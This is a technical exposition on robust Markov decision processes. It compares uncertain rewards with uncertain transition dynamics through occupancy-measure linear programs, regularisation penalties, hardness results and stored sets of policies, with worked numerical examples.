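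Because $P$ is fixed, a policy has the same occupancy measure whichever reward the adversary picks, so its return is linear in the reward. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives this linearity as the reason uncertain rewards are easier to handle than uncertain transition probabilities.

Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the polytope of occupancy measures. Choosing a policy amounts to choosing a point of $\mathcal{Q}$, so the planner can solve

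$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{Q}}\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mu^\top r,$$

where $\mu^\top r$ stands for occupancy times reward, added up over all state-action pairs.

Finding the worst case for a given policy is also simple. The planner solves a system of linear equations for the policy's occupancies, then minimises a linear function over $\mathcal{R}$. With uncertain dynamics, the same task can be NP-hard when the uncertainty set is not rectangular.

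### The linear program

Suppose the planner has $K$ candidate rewards, $r_1, \dots, r_K$. Grand-Clément writes the problem as a linear program in the occupancies and one extra variable $t$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & t\\
\text{subject to}\quad & t \le \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r_i(s,a) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, K,\\
& \sum_a \mu(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s,a,s')\, \mu(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s',\\
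& \mu(s,a) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } s, a.
\end{aligned}$$

The first $K$ constraints keep $t$ at or below the return under every candidate, so the largest possible $t$ is the best worst-case return. The remaining constraints ensure that $\mu$ is the occupancy measure of some policy. With two actions and 100 states, the program has 201 variables, compared with more than $10^{30}$ in the exact program for sa-rectangular dynamics.

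To read a policy off the solution, the planner divides each occupancy by the total for its state:

$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_b \mu(s,b)}.$$

If the total is zero, the policy never reaches the state and can take any action there.

In the machine example, suppose the breakdown probability and the discount factor are both one half. The reward is either the original one or an alternative in which running slowly pays 1.2 instead of 1 and a repair costs 3 instead of 2. "Always slow" returns 2 under the original reward and 2.4 under the alternative, while "always fast" returns 2.4 under the original and 2 under the alternative, so each policy has a worst-case return of 2. The solution to the linear program is the midpoint between their occupancy measures, with 1 unit of slow running, 0.8 of fast running and 0.2 of repair. The corresponding policy returns 2.2 under both rewards.

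The corresponding policy runs fast with probability 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. This is below one half because "always fast" spends less time in the working state than "always slow", so it contributes less to the working time at the midpoint.

The planner also needs to randomise in at most $K-1$ states, or one state if there are two candidate rewards. The linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region, where the number of positive occupancies exceeds the number of visited states by at most $K-1$. Each visited state has at least one positive occupancy, so at most $K-1$ of them can have more than one, and the policy randomises only in those.

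A reward set with infinitely many members can also lead to a linear program, provided that it is a polytope, $\mathcal{R} = \{r : Cr \ge d\}$. In principle the planner could list the corners of the polytope as candidates, but if each of 200 rewards can be anywhere in its own interval, there are $2^{200}$ corners. Linear programming duality avoids the list by replacing the adversary's minimisation with an equivalent maximisation:

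$$\min_{r:\, Cr \ge d} \mu^\top r \;=\; \max_{y \ge 0:\; C^\top y = \mu} d^\top y.$$

The planner then chooses $\mu$ and $y$ together in one program. Xu and Mannor used this method in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* for polytopes that are products over states. Grand-Clément points out that it works for any polytope, and that a similar method usually gives a convex program when the reward set is described by finitely many convex constraints.

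Xu and Mannor were concerned that a purely worst-case plan might do poorly under the estimated reward $r_0$. They therefore maximised a weighted average, with weight $\lambda$ on the return under $r_0$ and $1-\lambda$ on the worst-case return. By linearity, this is itself a reward-robust problem:

$$\lambda\, \mu^\top r_0 + (1-\lambda) \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mu^\top r \;=\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mu^\top \big(\lambda r_0 + (1-\lambda) r\big).$$

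Giving more weight to the estimate has the same effect as shrinking the uncertainty set towards it. Their algorithm finds the best policies for all values of $\lambda$ in one run. They tried it on a maintenance problem in which the cost of replacing a machine is known but the cost of running it is uncertain, especially when the machine is old. The policy that ignored uncertainty had an expected cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The fully robust policy had an expected cost of 18.76 and a worst-case cost of 25.68, about 12% higher and 12% lower respectively. Other values of $\lambda$ gave results in between.

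### Stationary policies and strong duality

For every history-dependent policy, there is a stationary policy with the same worst-case return. Dividing the history-dependent policy's occupancy measure for each state-action pair by the total for that state gives a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure. The two policies therefore have the same return under every reward in $\mathcal{R}$, and so the same worst-case return. This holds whatever the shape of $\mathcal{R}$, and compactness only ensures that the maximum and minimum exist.

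Strong duality follows almost as quickly if $\mathcal{R}$ is compact and convex. The return $\mu^\top r$ is linear in $\mu$ for fixed $r$ and linear in $r$ for fixed $\mu$. Both $\mathcal{Q}$ and $\mathcal{R}$ are compact and convex, so the classical minimax theorem applies directly:

$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{Q}}\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mu^\top r \;=\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{Q}}\; \mu^\top r.$$

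Rectangularity plays no part in either proof. Neither proof carries over to uncertain dynamics, because changing $P$ changes $\mathcal{Q}$.

### One state, two actions

Consider an MDP with a single state and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 1 pays $t$ and action 2 pays $1-t$, where $t$ is an unknown number between 0 and 1 that stays the same throughout. If the planner takes action 1 with probability $x$ at every step, the return is

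$$10\,\big[\,x t + (1-x)(1-t)\,\big].$$

For a fixed $x$, the return is linear in $t$, so the worst case is $t = 0$ or $t = 1$, and the guaranteed return is the smaller of $10x$ and $10(1-x)$. Always taking the same action guarantees a return of only 0. The best choice is $x = 1/2$, which earns exactly 5 whatever $t$ is. An adversary choosing first can pick $t = 1/2$, which makes every policy earn 5, as strong duality implies.

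A planner who never learns $t$ cannot guarantee more than 5, while one who knew $t$ before choosing a policy would earn between 5 and 10.

Grand-Clément's version of the example allows only $t = 0$ and $t = 1$. Mixing equally is still the best policy and still guarantees 5, because a linear function has the same minimum over two points as over the line segment between them. However, strong duality fails, because an adversary that chooses first must give one of the actions a reward of 1, and the planner then gets 10 by choosing that action.

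The history-dependent policies defined earlier can use past states and actions, but not past rewards. If the planner can also observe rewards and $t$ is either 0 or 1, a single reward reveals which action is better. The planner can choose at random once and then take the better action forever, which guarantees $0.5 + 9 = 9.5$. If $t$ can be anything from 0 to 1, neither action is better at $t = 1/2$, so observing rewards doesn't improve the guarantee. Grand-Clément shows that this result holds for every compact convex reward set. A planner who observes rewards may well get a higher return when $t$ is not 1/2, but the worst-case return doesn't reflect this.

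### When the starting state matters

Stationarity and duality don't require rectangularity, but without it there may be no single policy that is best from every starting state. We can extend the last example by calling its state B and adding a state A whose only action has reward $t$. The process never moves between the two states.

A planner who is sure to start in B should mix the two actions equally, as before. Now suppose that a fair coin decides between A and B. Always taking action 2 in B earns $10(1-t)$, while A earns $10t$, so the expected return is 5 whatever $t$ is. Mixing equally in B guarantees only 2.5, because $t$ could be 0. Action 2 does better because its reward is high exactly when A's is low, so the two offset each other. A planner who is sure to start in B has no reward from A to offset, and always taking action 2 guarantees only 0, because $t$ could be 1.

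The betting example used for uncertain dynamics works in the same way, and Grand-Clément also gives a version of it with uncertain rewards.

The robust Bellman equation does not account for this kind of insurance. It gives A a worst-case value of 0, using $t = 0$, and B a value of 5, for an average of 2.5, although the planner can guarantee 5. Gadot, Derman and colleagues prove in *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* that the equation replaces $\mathcal{R}$ with the smallest s-rectangular set containing it, just as it does with uncertain dynamics. But with uncertain rewards, the planner can use the linear program instead.

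### From a ball of rewards to a penalty

Often the planner has an estimated reward $r_0$ and a rough idea of how wrong it could be. Suppose that the true reward is $r_0 + e$, where the error $e$ has a Euclidean length of at most $\alpha$. The adversary wants to make $\sum \mu(s,a)\, e(s,a)$ as negative as possible. It does so by pointing $e$ in the opposite direction to $\mu$, which costs the planner $\alpha$ times the length of $\mu$. The worst-case return is therefore

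$$\min_{\|e\|_2 \le \alpha} R(\pi; P, r_0 + e) = R(\pi; P, r_0) - \alpha\, \|\mu^\pi\|_2.$$

The problem no longer contains a minimisation, so the planner only has to maximise the estimated return minus a penalty. Adding such a penalty to an objective is called regularisation. Every policy has the same total occupancy, $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the penalty is smallest when a policy spreads its time evenly over many state-action pairs.

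Gadot and colleagues derive the result for other norms too. If the bound on the error is $\|e\|_p \le \alpha$, the penalty is $\alpha \|\mu^\pi\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. For finite $q$, the worst reward is

$$r_0(s,a) - \alpha \left(\frac{\mu^\pi(s,a)}{\|\mu^\pi\|_q}\right)^{q-1},$$

which, for $q$ above 1, is lowest relative to the estimate where the policy spends the most time. If $p = 1$, the absolute errors add up to at most $\alpha$, and the adversary does best to spend the whole budget on the most visited pair. If $p = \infty$, every reward can fall by $\alpha$ independently of the others. The penalty is then $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy, so robust planning gives the same policy as ordinary planning with the estimated reward.

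The form of the penalty depends on whether the adversary has one budget for all the rewards, one for each state, or one for each state-action pair. The machine has three rewards, for running slowly, running fast and repairing. With a Euclidean radius of 1, the three uncertainty sets are a ball, a cylinder and a cube, respectively. The table applies each set to the machine, with its original reward as the estimate.

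| Uncertainty set | Penalty | Best policy for the machine | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular (cube) | $\sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, \alpha_{sa}$ | Always fast | 0.40 |
| s-rectangular (cylinder) | $\sum_s \mu(s)\, \alpha_s \lVert\pi(s)\rVert_2$ | Fast with probability 0.56 | 0.75 |
| General (ball) | $\alpha \lVert\mu\rVert_2$ | Fast with probability 0.62 | 0.98 |

Here $\mu(s)$ is the total occupancy of state $s$. The sa-rectangular penalty lowers each reward by its own radius, which leaves an ordinary MDP with a deterministic solution. The s-rectangular penalty encourages random choices within each state, and the general-ball penalty encourages the policy to spread its time over states as well as actions. At equal radii, the cube contains the cylinder and the cylinder contains the ball, so the guarantees improve down the table. The planner should choose the set that best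 describes the likely errors.

With a coupled set such as the general ball, the guarantee also depends on the reward staying the same throughout. Suppose a process alternates between two states with one action each, and the discount factor is 0.9. The occupancies are 5.26 and 4.74, so an adversary who picks one error vector from the ball can lower the return by at most $7.08\alpha$. An adversary who can choose a new error at every step can use the full radius on the current state each time, lowering the return by $10\alpha$. Gadot and colleagues remark that robust agents can handle rewards that vary over time within the uncertainty set. This example shows that their remark does not hold for coupled sets in general, although it does for stationary policies and rectangular sets.

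### Solving the regularised problem

For s-rectangular balls, the penalty fits into the Bellman equation, because it can be charged one state at a time:

$$v(s) = \max_{\pi(s)} \left\{ \sum_a \pi(s,a)\Big[\, r_0(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, v(s') \Big] - \alpha_s \|\pi(s)\|_2 \right\}.$$

This result is from Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*. They point out that a learning algorithm can then find a robust policy using only experience from the estimated model, without simulating the other rewards in the set.

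Derman and colleagues measured the time saved by using explicit penalties on a grid of 25 cells, with sa-rectangular uncertainty in both the rewards and the dynamics. Finding a policy took 0.03 seconds with the penalties and 98 to 119 seconds when a numerical solver found the worst case at each step. Ordinary planning took 0.01 seconds. Most of the gap comes from replacing a general-purpose solver with a formula, so a specialised method for finding the worst case would narrow it.

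The penalty for the general ball cannot be divided among states in this way, because changing the policy in one state changes the occupancies elsewhere, and with them the worst reward. In small problems, the planner can still maximise $\mu^\top r_0 - \alpha\|\mu\|_q$ over the occupancy polytope, which is a convex program. For larger problems, Gadot and colleagues use policy gradient, which repeatedly adjusts the action probabilities to raise the return. They prove that for $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, the shortfall from the best worst-case return shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps.

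### What the 2023 experiments found

Gadot and colleagues first compared the general ball with an s-rectangular set on random problems with 5, 10 or 15 states and five actions. They trained policies on an estimated reward, tested them on 1,000 rewards drawn from a normal distribution around it with correlated errors, and measured the average return in the worst 5% of draws. The general ball gave better results and was less sensitive to the choice of radius. They compared many radii, which matters because the s-rectangular set is larger than the ball at any given radius. However, they used only one random seed, and the correlated errors suited the general ball, which treats the rewards jointly.

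They also tested two simulated control tasks: Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to leave a valley, and Ant, where a four-legged robot has to walk forward. They added a penalty zone to the reward in each task. In Ant, for example, the robot lost reward while it was within a certain sideways distance of the centre line. The zone was 1 wide in training, and in testing its width ranged from 0 to 2 for Mountain Car and from 0 to 4 for Ant.

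Averaged over ten runs, the regularised method did better than both proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, and domain randomisation when the penalty zone was very different from the one in training. Domain randomisation did worse even though it had the advantage of training on varied rewards, since it varies the penalty zone during training.

The regularised method also beat PPO on the training reward itself. No policy can do better than the optimal one for that reward, so PPO had evidently not found it. Some of the improvement under changed rewards may therefore have come from better learning rather than robustness. Gadot and colleagues cite earlier evidence that regularisation can improve average performance.

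### Entropy bonuses

Many learning algorithms already include a regulariser to encourage exploration or stabilise learning. It is usually a bonus for the entropy of the action probabilities, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Derman and colleagues show that a reward-robust problem can produce the same bonus, but its uncertainty set must change with the policy. For each action, the errors in this set are at least $\ln(1/\pi(s,a))$. They are never negative, so every reward in the set is at least as high as the estimate. The robust problem therefore reproduces the entropy bonus exactly but doesn't protect the planner against rewards that are lower than estimated.

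A fixed uncertainty set is possible if the bonus is for the entropy of the states the policy visits. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that this form of regularisation exactly solves a reward-robust problem. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let $d(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)$, so that the visits add up to 1. Suppose the adversary can lower the reward in each state by $e(s)$, where negative values raise it, as long as $\sum_s \exp(e(s)) \le B$. The most damaging choice is $e(s) = \ln B + \ln d(s)$, and the worst-case return, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is

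$$(1-\gamma)\,R(\pi; P, r_0) \;-\; \ln B \;-\; \sum_s d(s) \ln d(s).$$

The last term, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the state visits. Because $\ln B$ is the same for every policy, maximising the worst-case return means maximising the estimated return plus an entropy bonus. The estimated reward is in the set if $B$ is at least the number of states.

*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* shows that the policy entropy bonus protects against an adversary with only local information, while the state entropy bonus protects against one that responds to the policy's overall behaviour. This resembles the difference between the s-rectangular and general penalties. State entropy is more relevant when errors are concentrated in one region, such as an unexpected obstacle on a robot's usual path, because it encourages the policy to use other routes as well.

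*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the duality between penalties and worst-case rewards to an objective that includes reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide learning. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) allows errors in both rewards and dynamics, with a separate set for each state-action pair. When the objective is expected return, handling the reward errors only requires replacing each average reward with the lowest average in its set. Errors in the dynamics are harder to handle. The 2025 paper on state entropy also proves that no bonus for policy entropy, state entropy or both can solve any robust problem with uncertain dynamics.

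## Why uncertain dynamics are harder than uncertain rewards

Planning with uncertain dynamics generally requires a rectangular uncertainty set or something equivalent, while planning with uncertain rewards does not. The reason is easiest to see by taking a few candidate models and comparing the policies' returns in each one.

### Returns in several models at once

Suppose there are $N$ candidate models with the same states, actions and starting distribution. A policy has one return in each model, and these $N$ numbers form its return vector. With two models, each return vector is a point in the plane. The reachable set of a class of policies is the set of all their return vectors. A policy is Pareto optimal within its class if no other policy in the class does at least as well in every model and better in at least one. The return vectors of the Pareto optimal policies make up the Pareto front.

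If the models share their dynamics and differ only in their rewards, a policy's return in each model is a linear function of the same occupancy measure. The reachable set is therefore a linear image of the occupancy polytope, so it is also a polytope, and deterministic stationary policies achieve its corners. Stationary policies can achieve every point in the set because they can produce every occupancy measure.

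In the machine example with two candidate rewards, the reachable set is the line segment from (2, 2.4), for "always slow", to (2.4, 2), for "always fast". Every point on it is Pareto optimal, and the worst-case planner picks the midpoint. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) cites a similar result for the standard multi-objective problem, that using the history adds nothing to the Pareto front.

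### Two models with different dynamics

Grand-Clément varies his start-and-goal example to show what changes when the dynamics differ. As before, the discount factor is one half and the goal pays 1 at every step. In model 1, the first action always reaches the goal and the second always fails, leaving the process at the start with no reward. In model 2, the outcomes are swapped. A success with the second action now earns an extra reward of 3 instead of 1, so it is worth 4 in total, while a success with the first action is still worth 1.

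A stationary policy takes the first action with some probability $x$ whenever the process is at the start. Its return vector is

$$\left(\frac{2x}{1+x},\; \frac{8(1-x)}{2-x}\right).$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, this point moves along a curve from (0, 4) down to (1, 0) that bulges away from the origin. The curve is not a convex set, since the midpoint of its two ends, (0.5, 2), is not on it. Missing that midpoint does not hurt the planner, because the stationary policy with $x = 1/3$ reaches (0.5, 3.2). The planner's loss comes from the better points that lie beyond the curve.

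History-dependent policies reach a whole quadrilateral, whose corners correspond to four simple plans.

| Plan | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the second action | 0 | 4 |
| Second action, then the first | 0.5 | 4 |
| First action, then the second | 1 | 2 |
| Always the first action | 1 | 0 |

The Pareto front is the edge from (0.5, 4) to (1, 2), and no stationary policy reaches any point on it. Suppose the planner takes the first action with probability $x$ at the first step and switches actions after a failure. The return vector is then $\big(\tfrac{1+x}{2},\, 4-2x\big)$. For any $x$ strictly between 0 and 1, this policy does better in both models than using the same $x$ at every step. With $x = 1/2$, for example, switching gives (0.75, 3), while the stationary policy gives (0.67, 2.67).

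The best worst-case return is 1 for history-dependent policies and about 0.93 for stationary ones. Every point on the edge from (1, 1) to (1, 2) has a worst-case return of 1, so all of them are equally good by the worst-case criterion, although (1, 2) is clearly preferable.

If the models shared the same dynamics, a planner could convert the switching policy into an equivalent stationary one by dividing its discounted use of each action in a state by the total for that state. Here that calculation gives a different answer in each model. For the switching policy with $x = 1/2$, the discounted use in model 1 is 0.75 for the first action at the start and 0.5 for the second, so the equivalent stationary policy has $x = 0.6$. In model 2 the two numbers are reversed, so the equivalent policy has $x = 0.4$. Each stationary policy matches the switching policy in one model but does worse in the other,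 and a planner who does not know which model is true cannot use both.

The history-dependent reachable set is always convex, even when the dynamics differ. Given two policies, the planner can reach any point between their return vectors by tossing a weighted coin at the start and following the selected policy throughout. The expected return in every model is then the same weighted average of the two policies' returns. A single history-dependent policy can reproduce the coin toss without storing its result by weighting the two policies according to how likely each was to have chosen the actions taken so far.

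*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) studies the probability of reaching a target under each of two possible kernels, without discounting. In one of its examples, no policy with finite memory can achieve a certain point on the Pareto front.

### Rewards reweight visits, dynamics change them

For a stationary policy, let $L$ be the matrix of state-to-state probabilities, averaged over the policy's actions, and let $r^\pi$ list the expected reward in each state. The return is

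$$R(\pi; P, r) = p_0^\top (I - \gamma L)^{-1} r^\pi = p_0^\top \left(I + \gamma L + \gamma^2 L^2 + \cdots\right) r^\pi.$$

The reward appears once, as a factor at the end, so changing it alters how much each visit is worth but not the visits themselves. The dynamics appear inside a matrix inverse, or equivalently in every power of $L$, so changing one transition probability affects where the process is at the next step and, through that, at every step after it.

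In the machine example, "always fast" returns $3.2 - 0.4c$ if a repair costs $c$. Each extra unit of cost lowers the return by 0.4, whatever the cost was before. If the breakdown probability is $q$ and a repair costs 2, the return is

$$\frac{8-4q}{2+q}.$$

Raising $q$ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the return by 0.71, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the return by only 0.58. The returns at 0.25 and 0.75 average 2.46, but the return at the average probability, 0.5, is 2.4. When only the rewards vary, the average of the returns always equals the return under the average reward.

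When only one state has uncertain transitions, the return is a ratio of two linear functions, so it only rises or only falls along a straight line between two kernels. With more uncertain states, the return can include products of their transition probabilities. Suppose a route gives a reward only if the first of two gates is open and the second is closed, and each gate is open with the same unknown probability $p$. The chance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, which is zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$ and highest in the middle. An adversary who searches for the worst kernel in small steps can then get stuck at one end even though the other is worse for the planner, for instance because another reward also depends on $p$.

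### Two candidate rewards against two candidate kernels

When the candidate rewards are given as a finite list, the worst-case problem is the linear program described earlier. With uncertain dynamics, the problem is NP-hard for just two candidate kernels, even over history-dependent policies. The difficulty is in choosing the policy, since evaluating one only requires computing its return under each kernel and taking the smaller value.

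A small construction shows why. It uses a list of whole numbers, $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and a journey of up to $n$ steps. At step $t$, the planner presses a left or a right button. Under kernel 1, the journey continues with probability $1/s_t$ after the left button and with probability 1 after the right one. Kernel 2 swaps these probabilities. A journey that stops early earns a reward of 0, while one that lasts all $n$ steps incurs a penalty of 1.

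Let $A$ be the product of the numbers at the steps where the planner presses left, and $B$ the product of the others. The chance of the penalty is $1/A$ under kernel 1 and $1/B$ under kernel 2. Since $AB$ equals $S$, the product of the whole list, the average of the two chances is at least $1/\sqrt{S}$, with equality only if $A = B$. Randomising only averages over such plans, so it cannot lower this bound. Using the history doesn't help either, because while the journey continues the planner observes only its own presses, which it already knows. The larger of the two chances is at least their average, so the planner can keep it down to $1/\sqrt{S}$ exactly when the numbers split into two groups with equal products.

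The numbers 2, 3 and 6 can be split into {2, 3} and {6}, which have equal products, and the chance of the penalty is then 1/6 under both kernels. The numbers 2, 3 and 5 have no such split, so the planner ends up slightly above the bound. Deciding whether a long list has such a split is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for many other problems. Discounting makes no difference, because the penalty always falls at the same step.

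The same construction applies to a planner who maximizes the average return over the two kernels instead of the worst-case return, because the average also reaches $1/\sqrt{S}$ only with an equal split. Grand-Clément lists both discounted problems as NP-hard. With shared dynamics, averaging is even easier than worst-case planning, because a weighted average of the returns equals the return under the weighted average reward, so the planner solves one ordinary MDP.

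Since the reachable set of history-dependent policies is convex in both cases, convexity alone does not make the problem easy. With shared dynamics, the set may have an enormous number of corners, but the flow constraints describe the underlying occupancy polytope briefly. With two kernels, a policy has two occupancy measures, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. For a stationary policy, both must give the same action probabilities in every state, which means that

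$$\mu_1(s,a)\,\mu_2(s,b) = \mu_1(s,b)\,\mu_2(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s, a, b.$$

These conditions multiply unknowns together, so they do not fit into a linear program.

Raskin and Sankur prove a parallel result for reaching a target with at least a given probability under each of two kernels. The problem is NP-hard over all policies, even when the process never returns to a state it has left. They contrast this with the case of several targets under shared dynamics, where a fast method exists if the process stays in any target it reaches. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (2014) shows that without this condition, deciding whether a policy can reach every target with certainty is PSPACE-complete, which is thought to be harder still. The policy may also need memory that grows exponentially with the number of targets, because it has to remember which ones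 it has already visited. The objective is then no longer a sum of rewards for individual visits.

Raskin and Sankur show that finite memory is enough to come arbitrarily close to any achievable pair of probabilities, but their approximation procedure needs doubly exponential storage. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) gives an approximation algorithm for any finite number of kernels and a broader class of objectives.

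### False optima

Restricting the planner to simpler policies does not remove the difficulty. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) proves that two kernels are enough to make the problem NP-hard for policies that depend only on the current state and the step number, whether or not they may randomise. It also shows that gradual improvement can fail.

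This version of his example uses doors and lights. The planner chooses door A or door B, sees a red or green light, then chooses "stop" or "go". Behind door A, stopping gives a reward of 0 and going gives −1. Behind door B, going gives 1 and stopping gives −1. Under kernel 1, the light is red behind door A and green behind door B. Under kernel 2, the colours are reversed. The policy's choice of "stop" or "go" can depend on the light but not on the door.

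Choosing door B and always going earns 1 under either kernel. Suppose the planner starts from the policy "door A, always stop", which earns 0. Choosing door B slightly more often lowers the return, because the policy still stops there. Going slightly more often on either colour also lowers the worst-case return, because under one of the kernels that colour means door A. Every small change therefore lowers the worst-case return, although a large change would raise it to 1. With a single known kernel, the planner could first switch to "go" on the colour for door B, which wouldn't change the return because it never sees that colour, and then start choosing door B.

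Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, find the same kind of trap in a discounted problem with three states and two kernels. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and every small change makes it worse, even though another policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1. A gradient method that starts at the first policy and takes small steps stays near it. The example refutes published convergence guarantees for uncertain dynamics, including one from an earlier paper by Kitamura. Kitamura and colleagues also prove that these traps do not occur when only the costs are uncertain, provided the process has some chance of starting in every state.

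The advantage of uncertain rewards depends on being allowed to randomise. Suppose each step offers a prize, which one action wins under the first candidate reward and the other wins under the second. Choosing by a fair coin toss each time guarantees half the total value in expectation. A deterministic policy can guarantee half only if the prizes split into two groups of equal value, and deciding whether they do is another NP-complete problem. Uncertain dynamics can be harder still when policies must be deterministic. For an adversary with a limited budget, *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) proves that the version with uncertain transitions is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard. Problems at this level involve deciding whether some plan works against every possible reply, and computer scientists believe they are harder than NP-complete ones.

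### When both are uncertain

A planner who is unsure of both rewards and dynamics can use an uncertainty set of reward-dynamics pairs. If the reward depends on the next state, a new problem appears even when this set is convex. The return depends on the reward only through its expected value at each step, which is calculated by multiplying two uncertain quantities, the reward for each next state and the probability of going there, and summing over next states.

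Grand-Clément illustrates this with one action that leads to state A or state B. In one pair of transition probabilities and rewards, the action always leads to A and all rewards are 0. In another, it always leads to B, and the reward for arriving there is 1. A convex set that contains both pairs must also contain their mixtures. With weight $\lambda$ on the second pair, the probability of reaching B and the reward for arriving there are both $\lambda$, so the expected reward is $\lambda^2$.

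The expected rewards form a parabola instead of a straight line when plotted against the probability of reaching B. At $\lambda = 1/2$ the expected reward is 1/4, whereas the midpoint of a straight line between the two ends would be at 1/2. The set of expected rewards and probabilities determines the return, and it is not convex even though the original set of pairs is.

When rewards and transition probabilities are uncertain together, evaluating a policy is NP-hard, even if the uncertainty set is convex and s-rectangular. If the rewards were known, evaluating a policy over such a set would mean solving an ordinary MDP. Grand-Clément's proof, which ChatGPT also found, resembles the clique argument for factor sets but needs only one uncertain step. From a starting state, the process moves to one node of a network and stays there. The adversary chooses the probability of each node, and arriving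 at a node costs the planner the total probability of that node's neighbours. The expected cost is the probability that two independent draws from the adversary's distribution give linked nodes, so the worst-case cost again determines the size of the largest clique. The uncertainty set is rectangular because only the starting state has uncertain parameters.

The problem disappears if rewards do not depend on the next state. The expected reward is then the reward itself, so the set of expected rewards and dynamics is the original set of rewards and dynamics. If that set is convex, compact and s-rectangular, the main theorem for uncertain dynamics still holds. Grand-Clément notes that most papers on joint uncertainty assume rewards do not depend on the next state, though this restricts the problem.

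In an ordinary MDP, one can avoid the restriction by adding an extra state for each transition and giving the reward there. With uncertain rewards, this can fail because the rewards for two transitions from the same state may depend on a common unknown. After the extra states are added, that unknown affects the rewards of two different states, so the uncertainty set is no longer rectangular.

Reward uncertainty needs to be rectangular once the dynamics are uncertain too. Kitamura and colleagues combine a finite sa-rectangular set of kernels with a finite list of cost functions that depend only on the current state and action. The Bellman equation could handle the uncertain kernels alone, and a linear program could handle the uncertain costs alone. Together they make it NP-hard to find even an approximately optimal stationary policy. The linear program needs fixed occupancy constraints, but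 these change with the kernel, and the Bellman equation cannot handle costs that are linked across states.

The problem remains hard when only a limited number of states can have errors, if the adversary fixes the errors in advance. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) proves that this version is NP-hard for both history-dependent and simpler policies, even when the possible reward-dynamics pairs in each state form a line segment.

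## Why worst-case planning returns one policy

Zahavy and colleagues remarked that solutions to robust MDPs are "typically composed of a single policy" to explain how their own problem differs. They vary the reward instead of the dynamics, and they build a set of policies instead of one. The first difference does not cause the second, because the solution of a reward-robust MDP is also a single policy. The number of policies depends on whether the planner chooses a policy before or after learning which model is true.

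### Two orders of choice

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be an uncertainty set of rewards, dynamics or both, and let $R(\pi; m)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ in model $m$. Worst-case planning solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}}\; R(\pi; m).$$

The planner commits to a policy $\pi$, the adversary then picks a model $m$, and the process runs. The planner chooses only once, so the solution is one policy by definition. That policy may use the history or randomize. Even a policy that begins by choosing at random between two quite different rules counts as one, because the probabilities of that choice are the same in every model.

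Zahavy and colleagues give the planner a second choice:

$$\max_{\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n}\; \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}}\; \max_{i}\; R(\pi_i; m).$$

The planner first stores $n$ policies. The adversary then picks a reward function $m$. Finally, the planner sees $m$ and runs whichever stored policy has the highest return under $m$, a rule called a set-max policy. Without this last step, there would be no reason to store more than one policy. When $n = 1$, the planner has no choice to make at the end, and the problem is the same as worst-case planning.

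In apprenticeship learning, an agent imitates an expert without being told the reward, looking for a policy that does as well as the expert under any reward. Without the expert, this problem becomes a reward-robust MDP, and Zahavy and colleagues note that its solution is a single policy. Algorithms for this problem often return a mixture, which picks one of several policies at random, without using the reward, and then runs it. Once the reward is known, running the best of these policies is at least as good as picking one at random, and usually better.

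Researchers in robust optimisation, the study of decisions under worst-case uncertainty, call the problem with a stored set K-adaptability. *K-Adaptability in Two-Stage Mixed-Integer Robust Optimization* (2017) defines it as fixing $K$ policies now and selecting the best of them after observing the uncertain value. This is a compromise between using one decision for every case and working out a new one for each. A courier firm might give its drivers three fixed routes and let them pick one each morning after the traffic report. *Faster Algorithms for Min-max-min Robustness for Combinatorial Problems with Budgeted Uncertainty* (2018) studies the version in which the only advance decision is which $k$ solutions to prepare. The name "min-max-min" refers to the same order of choice, with costs in place of rewards.

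### Why a stored set cannot raise the worst case

A stored set gives the planner more freedom than a single policy, but less than choosing any policy at all after seeing the model. The three worst-case values are therefore in this order:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{m} R(\pi; m) \;\le\; \max_{\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n} \min_{m} \max_{i} R(\pi_i; m) \;\le\; \min_{m} \max_{\pi} R(\pi; m).$$

The first inequality holds because the planner can include the best single policy in the set. The second holds because no stored policy can do better in a model than the best policy for that model. The set's return in each model $m$ is therefore at most $\max_\pi R(\pi; m)$, so its lowest return is at most the lowest of these values.

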